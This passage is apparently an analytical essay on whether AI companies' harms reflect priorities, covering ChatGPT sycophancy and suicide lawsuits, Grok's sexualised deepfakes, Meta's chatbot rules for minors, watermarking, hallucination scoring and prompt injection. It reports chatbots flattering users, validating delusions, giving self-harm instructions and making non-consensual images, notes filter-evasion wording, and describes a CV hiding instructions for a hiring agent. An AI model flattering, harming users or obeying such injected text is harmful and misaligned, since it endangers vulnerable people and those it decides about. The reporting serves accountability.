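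OpenAI took days to withdraw HH but more than three months to replace GG, possibly for commercial reasons. HH annoyed the company's most vocal users, so withdrawing it served both safety and the business, whereas GG harmed a minority and pleased many others. The reason may also be technical. Engineers could withdraw HH by restoring an old model, but they had to train a new one to keep GG's abilities without its flattery. Georgetown Law says there is no single or quick fix for sycophancy, which depends on training data, rewards, instructions and the conversation.

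In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, even if its only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This addresses the failure much better than a new test alone would. But according to Georgetown Law, by the end of July OpenAI had not published technical details of its repairs or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

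### The break reminder

OpenAI's staff had worried about emotional dependence for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

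In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied the matter properly for the first time. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes.

The safety researchers suggested having ChatGPT remind people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team to do this. Three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had suffered.

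The sceptics had a point, since lonely or unwell people may talk to a chatbot more. But weak evidence is often enough to justify testing a minor feature like a break reminder, which OpenAI could have tried on a few users and dropped if it did no good. Nobody in the published account says that managers rejected the reminder to protect usage figures, so it would be wrong to call this a knowing trade-off. It looks more like neglect, in a company where safety researchers doubted that the product team would welcome their idea.

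### The Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the suicide of their son Adam. He had died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the update it later withdrew, so HH cannot have contributed to his death. According to the *Times*, ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions shortly before he died.

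According to Courthouse News, the suit makes seven legal claims, including wrongful death, negligence and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes the most important allegation for judging OpenAI's priorities. The Raines say that OpenAI had technology to identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If a court finds this true, it will be strong evidence that OpenAI was unwilling rather than unable to act.

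OpenAI gave a different account the same day in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and that automatic filters blocked answers that broke this training. It admitted that the filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The dispute is therefore about why OpenAI's protections against self-harm were not better.

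The *Times* investigation supports part of the Raines' complaint. While disturbing conversations were spreading in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and, as the law required, child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. This fits the idea that a company puts more effort into harms it expects to be held accountable for. Because OpenAI had not looked for signs of distress, it did not know how many people were in trouble.

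### The October figures

OpenAI announced parental controls on the day of the lawsuit, and by November parents could get an alert if a child showed signs of planning self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave the first estimates of how many users might be in crisis. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

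| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% | 50% to 97% |

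The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* puts the total at about three million people a week. That seems to be the sum of the three groups, and is probably a little high because some people belong to more than one. It also doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since many people had psychosis or suicidal thoughts before they used a chatbot. The *Times* looked for direct evidence of harm and found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

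OpenAI's headline claim was that its latest update had cut undesired answers by 65% to 80% compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5, not with GPT-4o. The automated scores rose even more steeply, but the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will usually do better than an old one on cases chosen because the old one handled them badly.

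The clinicians' judgements are more modest and more informative, because they compare the new model directly with GPT-4o. OpenAI recruited the clinicians, who agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But outsiders also found an improvement. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages.

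The updated model dates from early October, about seven weeks after the version OpenAI compared it with and less than six weeks after the Raines sued. Such a fast improvement suggests that much of the harm had been avoidable with methods OpenAI already had. The lawsuit does not explain all of the improvement, since Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had presented work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June. OpenAI also had to consult more than 170 clinicians and define a good answer, but it could have started that work years earlier, when Krueger raised her concerns. The extra effort did not eliminate the problem, since clinicians still found roughly half as many bad answers on hard cases as before.

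### What a working safeguard costs

If the 0.15% in OpenAI's estimate for weekly users also applied to conversations, 1,500 in a million would be with people at risk of suicide. A detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would find 1,425 and miss 75. It would also flag 9,985 of the 998,500 conversations in which nobody was at risk, so seven out of eight alarms would be false.

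OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when very accurate. If 800 million people had one conversation each in a week, this imaginary detector would raise about 8 million false alarms. A stricter version that caught only 80% of the people at risk but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations instead of 9,985, but it would miss 300 people at risk instead of 75.

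The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. A novelist who sees an unnecessary crisis number loses a few seconds. A call to the police could be frightening or dangerous, and ending a conversation could leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not report self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The risk of false alarms is therefore a good reason to hesitate before sending every alarm to a human reviewer or the authorities, but it does little to justify withholding automatic offers of help.

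False alarms are also a weaker excuse when the warning signs continue for months. Suppose the detector acts only after flagging two conversations by the same person. If its mistakes were independent, then in a population of a million with 1,500 people at risk, it would correctly flag about 1,354 people and wrongly flag only about 100. Real mistakes are not independent, since a novelist writing about suicide might set it off every day, but repeated alarms are still much better evidence than one. The Raines allege that OpenAI had comprehensive records of the themes of Adam's conversations and never stopped the conversations.

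In another case, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI also lost some goodwill by reducing flattery. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating, and its replies challenged delusions. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. After these complaints, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option and kept it until 2026. In the meantime, it redirected sensitive conversations to safer models, which reduced some of the danger while letting people keep the personality they liked.

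Adults may reasonably prefer a warmer chatbot, and most of those who asked for GPT-4o were probably not in crisis. But some of the people most attached to it may have been among those it was most likely to hurt. OpenAI's study had found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months earlier OpenAI had told the public, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." The memo does not quite contradict this, because the number of daily active users doesn't measure how long people spend on ChatGPT. It does show that the company thought the safer model was hurting it commercially. Also in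 October, OpenAI began letting customers choose among personalities, including a "friendly" one.

### The lawsuits by late 2026

The Raines' suit was the first of many. In November 2025 six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven more (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too soon, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Four of the seven users had died by suicide. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve cases together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide who is right.

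State governments have since sued OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed their own suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. To win on the main accusation, the states may only need to prove that OpenAI misled people about the chatbot it sold, not that it could have built a safer one.

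By December the San Francisco group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI reported its improvements. His father alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas and kept talking to him after he expressed suicidal thoughts. If this is true, the new safeguards failed him, but one death doesn't show whether such failures have become rarer.

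No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable for any of these deaths. The company argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would shield it from the stricter rules of product liability. If it wins that argument, it will pay for less of the harm and have less financial reason to prevent more.

### Which parts were honest mistakes?

The faulty training was probably an honest mistake. Engineers combined changes that had each looked useful, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone wanted a model as absurd as HH. The decision to launch it is harder to excuse. Managers misjudged a warning from the people whose job was to notice such problems, and OpenAI's rules let a good A/B test result outweigh that warning. Those rules reflected the company's priorities, even if the managers' misjudgement was sincere.

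The missing sycophancy test and the late search for users in distress are consistent with underinvestment. The return to GG is consistent with a knowing trade-off, because Altman had publicly acknowledged its flattery and the company kept it for its other abilities. Executives had received strange emails from users in March, and the MIT study had linked heavy use to poor outcomes. But the published evidence does not establish that, when they restored GG, they understood that its flattery could help drive some users into psychosis. Internal messages from that week could show whether they did, and the lawsuits may make those messages public.

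OpenAI's later conduct counts against the view that it prioritised only usage. It made a less flattering model the default, and it kept improving that model's answers to people in crisis after some users had complained that the model was cold. But OpenAI acted mostly after the harm had become public, and within weeks it treated the model's loss of warmth as a commercial problem.

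## Which harms trace back to a rule or product decision?

ChatGPT's flattery came from a training process that OpenAI's engineers had partly misjudged. Other harms follow more directly from something a company wrote down or approved, such as a rule about what a chatbot may say or a new button in an app. It is less plausible that a company is unable to fix these harms, because it can delete a rule or remove a button. But it may not have foreseen them, or may struggle to prevent them while keeping a popular feature.

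### Grok's sexualised images of real people

xAI had been adding image tools to Grok for more than a year before the scandal of December 2025. Canada's privacy regulator lists the steps in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Grok began generating images in August 2024. In spring 2025 xAI let people on X tag the @Grok account in a public thread and ask it to make or alter a picture, which then appeared in the thread for everyone to see. In July xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted.

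Estimates vary, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). It classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised and applied that share to all 4.6 million (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

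With a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, and chance could move it by a fifth in either direction. Misclassification is a bigger worry for both figures. CCDH used AI to help sort the pictures, as heise online's *Analyses* notes, and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. The *New York Times* put the total at 1.8 million, but it counted only images of women, over nine days. The difference between the two totals hardly matters for judging xAI's conduct.

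X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they noticed the problem on 28 December and immediately began searching for offending images. The UK's media regulator contacted X on 5 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 8 January xAI blocked the @Grok account from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited that account's image tools to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January.

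The first block seems to have helped a lot. The non-profit AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January, and over half showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. The paywall may explain some of the fall, since it changed who was making images.

But the repair was far from complete. In mid-January Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked Grok to sexualise them. It did so in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 when they tried again at the end of the month. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also reports that Grok complied even when users said the subjects had not consented. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that on 9 March campaigners showed an Amsterdam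 court that Grok could still undress people in images. In June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly.

Reuters also tried the same or very similar requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused. Wired had reported in December that people were sharing tricks for getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put women in bikinis. People needed tricks because those chatbots refused plain requests, which Grok often fulfilled.

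#### xAI's defence

X and xAI say they never intended Grok to make such images, and that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The companies also say "adversarial users" got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". At the Dutch hearing, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools.

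The last point is probably true, but it explains only the images that remain after a serious effort to block them. The coded words are a poor excuse for the rest. They can get past a filter that checks the request, but a filter that checks the finished picture should recognise a nearly naked person whatever the user typed. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it already filtered both requests and results, so it had the basic technique and was applying it too loosely.

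The regulator concluded that X and xAI could have launched a safer tool "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits". The priority reading depends on almost exactly this claim, but the regulator supports it with legal reasoning and does not estimate the engineering cost. The rivals' refusals and the rapid fall in January are better evidence for the claim.

The regulator's evidence about what the companies knew is more damaging. In an internal assessment, xAI recognised that people might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It relied on existing safeguards and on limiting what people could generate without logging in, and it rated the occasional production of sexual deepfakes a "low" risk. It did not separately assess the @Grok account, which posts its pictures publicly. X did not update its own assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight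 months after the launch.

X made a similar omission in Europe. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report on the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Headcounts can mislead, but three people seem too few to have tested a product with tens of millions of users.

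#### Who decided, and why?

So underinvestment and haste both look likely. Several American states go further and allege a knowing trade-off. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to set Grok apart from its competitors with sexual content, and that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). New Mexico sued Musk personally about a week later, alleging that the companies ignored staff warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

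The states still have to prove these claims, but some of the public record supports them. xAI openly marketed a "spicy mode" for making nudity. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, recalls that Musk first laughed at the altered pictures and praised X's user growth while such pictures kept appearing. That suggests he did not take the harm seriously at first, but promoting risqué adult content is not the same as deciding to tolerate sexual images of children.

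By late 2026 regulators had made findings but had not forced a complete repair. On 26 March the Amsterdam court ordered X and xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people living in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). In June the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies had broken privacy law, and declined to treat the matter as resolved. X had told the office that violations had fallen by about half, but had not given the starting number. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October without a finding, and the European Commission's investigation was still pending in December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

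The Canadian regulator had also asked the companies to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, saying their new measures made a suspension unnecessary, and kept the tool running. SpaceX had estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, according to Clubic. Jess Asato, a British MP whom users targeted after she criticised Musk, has asked the High Court in London to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making such images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins, xAI will have to show how far it can protect at least one person from these images.

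### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The document allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

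The technical limits that can make a chatbot break a good rule don't explain why a company writes a bad one. Meta's rules allowed conversations that the company could have forbidden in one sentence. Meta removed the passages allowing them after Reuters asked about them and before the article appeared. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that the company had enforced those policies unevenly.

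Several departments had approved this document, and Meta had already had a public warning in April 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Both facts make a mistake a less likely explanation, though mistakes do slip into long documents.

Documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico, which went to trial in February 2026, revealed more about who made the decisions. Reuters reported in January that, according to the filing, Meta's child safety staff had objected in early 2024 to plans for romantic AI companions. According to the summary of a meeting that February, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, calling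 it Zuckerberg's decision.

Meta accused the state of quoting selectively. It pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-age characters for romance. That correction is fair on explicit content, but it doesn't explain why senior people turned down parental controls, a known safeguard that staff had proposed. Their refusal is better evidence of unwillingness than anything in the published record on Grok.

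At the end of August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In October it announced parental controls, about a year and a half after the employee's message. In January 2026, with a trial approaching, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, so it could evidently do without the feature for a while.

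### The text watermark that OpenAI held back

Teachers often want to know whether a student or ChatGPT wrote an essay. A watermark can help by hiding a statistical pattern in the chatbot's choice of words. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on the problem at OpenAI, described one method in a 2022 lecture.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, p, and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which may be parts of words.) In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the last few words together determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The model then picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p). To anyone without the key, r looks random, and each word is still chosen with probability p, so the writing is no worse. But the chosen words tend to have a high r. A detector with the key can recalculate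 r for every word in the essay and add up −ln(1 − r).

Ordinary text scores 1 per word on average. Suppose watermarked text averages 1.3, a figure invented for illustration. An ordinary 400-word essay would typically score within 20 points of 400, while a watermarked one would score about 520, a gap that chance would almost never produce. For a 25-word passage, the scores would be about 25 and 32.5, with a typical variation of 5, so the detector would often be wrong. The method therefore works much better on essays than on single sentences.

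In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had had a working detector for ChatGPT's text for about a year. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% effective when there was enough text. In a survey by OpenAI, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival's product did not. In another survey that OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one. According to the *Journal*, Altman took part in the discussions and encouraged the project but did not push for its release.

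OpenAI replied that the watermark survived light paraphrasing but was easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT for help with writing in English as a second language. It was separately researching how to attach signed records of origin to text, which might avoid false accusations altogether.

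These are reasonable objections. As with alerts about suicidal users, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms, and here each one could lead to an accusation of cheating. A watermark would also catch lazy cheats more often than careful ones. But lazy cheating is common, and OpenAI could have set a stricter threshold or first given the detector to a few schools. The survey suggests that commercial worries had some influence, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether they decided the matter. Holding back an imperfect detector is still much easier to defend than leaving Grok's image tool running.

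Google, by contrast, began watermarking text from Gemini in May 2024. It later published its method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* and released the code. In a trial with about 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers almost identically, which undermines any claim that watermarks make answers worse. The trial didn't address OpenAI's commercial worry, because it didn't test whether users would leave a chatbot that could expose their use of AI.

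Governments have since made the decision less voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. This requirement took effect in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound but not text. OpenAI has less reason to fear losing users to a rival without a watermark where the law also binds that rival.

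### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them romantic. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had killed himself that February after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

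At first, Character.AI tried to make its product safer for teenagers while still letting them use open-ended chat. In December 2024 it announced a separate, more restrictive model for them, and it later added reports for parents. On 29 October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day, and it introduced age checks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

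Character.AI said it was responding to questions from regulators and news reports about how teenagers use chatbots. By then more families had sued, the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it and several other companies, and two senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle the lawsuits by Garcia and several other families.

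Character.AI banned under-18s from using a popular feature, but they made up less than a tenth of its users, according to its chief executive, so the company kept most of its business. Some teenagers also lost something they valued. The ban shows that a company can accept a real loss to prevent harm, even if it took more than a year of legal pressure. The company did not need a better language model to impose the ban, but it did need a way to estimate users' ages, and some children will get past any such check.

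### How quickly did each company act?

| Case | Exposure | Main response | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | X and xAI notice the problem, 28 December 2025 | First block on the @Grok account, 8 January 2026 | 11 days | Grok could still undress people in March |
| Meta's rules | Questions from Reuters, August 2025 | Meta deletes the passages before publication | Days | Teenagers could still use AI characters |
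| OpenAI's watermark | *Wall Street Journal* report, August 2024 | OpenAI explains its objections | No release followed | Teachers still lacked the detector |
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | End of open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | 13 months | Children who get past the age checks |

Meta made the fastest repair, but it is the least informative about how the company's products behave. Deleting a written rule takes minutes, and a chatbot may behave as before until engineers retrain it. The speed does show that no technical obstacle had kept the rule in place and that Meta did not want to defend it in public.

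xAI's first block is more revealing because it changed what Grok produced. The share of images with scantily clad people fell by about four-fifths within two weeks, too soon for much new research, so xAI could probably have prevented a large part of the harm before the launch. The images that Grok went on making could reflect a harder technical problem, or a company that relaxed once the worst headlines had passed.

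A company's delay in fixing a harm is poor evidence that it couldn't have acted sooner. Character.AI took 13 months to make a change that mostly required willingness, and OpenAI already had a detector for AI-written text. The companies' incentives explain the delays better than inability does. Nobody was suing OpenAI over undetected essays, whereas regulators on several continents were questioning X about publicly visible images.

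A quick repair also doesn't prove that a company knew about the harm beforehand. xAI had considered the danger and badly underestimated it, which is negligent but different from accepting millions of images for the sake of growth. Only records from before the harm was exposed can show whether a company knew about it and accepted it, and Meta's staff messages about parental controls come closest so far.

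## Which everyday harms persist although fixing them would pay?

Some failures hurt paying customers, who may cancel. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to stop these failures and have worked on them for years. Yet every leading model still sometimes states falsehoods with confidence, and agents still report completing work they haven't done.

If companies can't stop the failures that lose them customers, they may also be unable to stop the ones that cost them little. Critics would then be wrong to treat an unresolved harm as a sign of indifference. This is the best objection to the view that unresolved harms show what developers prioritise, but it works only if a fix would be profitable and developers know of no way to do much better.

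### Confident false statements

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. The four trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text, and they prove that it will then produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. The proof uses the model to classify statements, half of them true and half random errors, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model generates falsehoods at a rate at least about twice that at which it misclassifies statements.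 So if it misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthdays it produces will be wrong, less two corrections that are usually small.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. The number of facts that appear only once in the text is a good guide to how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

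*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which resembles the floor in the cost model. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can say "I don't know". The limits therefore guarantee some ignorance, but not false statements. The two sources are compatible if the baseline applies to models that try to answer everything.

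In the second stage, developers refine the model and measure it against standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, guessing would earn 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, while abstaining would still earn 0.

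With that penalty, guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure. For any threshold t, the right penalty is t/(1 − t), which gives 1 for 50% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want test-setters to state the threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

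OpenAI's results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the rule matters. The last three columns apply different penalties to OpenAI's percentages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
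| Imaginary model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini scores higher under the usual rule, although it was wrong three times out of four. The newer model does far better under either penalty, but a useless model that never answers scores higher than both.

### Is a bad scoring rule a limit or a choice?

OpenAI calls changing how tests are scored "a straightforward fix". No developer can impose it alone, because outsiders write many of the tests. A developer that trains its model to admit ignorance may also rank below rivals whose models guess. But developers choose what to train for and which scores to advertise. GPT-5-thinking-mini scored two points lower on accuracy than o4-mini but gave about a third as many wrong answers. The scoring rule is better described as a choice many companies make together than as a technical limit.

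A more serious worry is that users would leave if chatbots often declined to answer. People notice at once when a chatbot won't answer, but may never find out that a date it gave was wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones. If customers also prefer confident answers, fixing hallucinations may not be profitable, in which case hallucinations would no longer support the objection.

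The worry is weaker where mistakes have serious consequences. A nurse checking a dose needs a higher confidence threshold for answers than someone looking for a story idea, and a developer could offer both. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, already runs a test of legal work in which one material hallucination cancels all credit for an otherwise perfect answer. Searching the web also reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, though Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

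The latest results suggest that developers have a lot of control over how often their models hallucinate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In late 2026 two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4%, so they can't have been wrong on more than 4% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, and its hallucination rate was about 57%.

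A year earlier the positions were nearly reversed. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first because of its low hallucination rate, although its net score was only slightly above 0. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was accurate but still hallucinated frequently. Claude Opus 5 later answered more often when it was uncertain, which The Decoder says raised its hallucination rate by 14 percentage points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern in Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions. It answered more questions correctly than Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was also higher (72.6% against 63.6%), and the net score didn't change.

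Artificial Analysis has since changed its questions, so scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable, but a fixed limit can't easily explain shifts this large within a year. A low rate doesn't require a giant model either, since the small LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%. Anthropic seems to have accepted more false answers in exchange for more true ones. Many customers may want that, since Fable 5.2 also has the best net score, but it is still a choice about priorities.

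Test-setters have begun to change the incentive. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in the company's main index and avoiding hallucination 5%. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and would guess a fifth of the rest correctly. If it guesses, it gets 68% right but has a hallucination rate of 100% because it never abstains, so it gets 6.8 index points. If it abstains when it doesn't know, it gets 11 points, 6 for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. But another test in the same index, HLE-Diamond, still counts only right answers.

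### Instructions hidden in web pages and documents

Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, is a better example of a flaw that nobody knows how to remove. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about it in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, describes a recruitment system that follows hidden instructions in a CV to approve the candidate.

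Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can fix this by making the database treat the form's contents as data, which it handles differently from commands. A language model, however, receives its instructions and any outside text as a single sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the outside text and train the model to give it less weight, but these are attempts to add a boundary that the technology lacks. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection.

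OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 with an agent that could act on web pages for paying subscribers. At the time, the company's head of security, Dane Stuckey, openly called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

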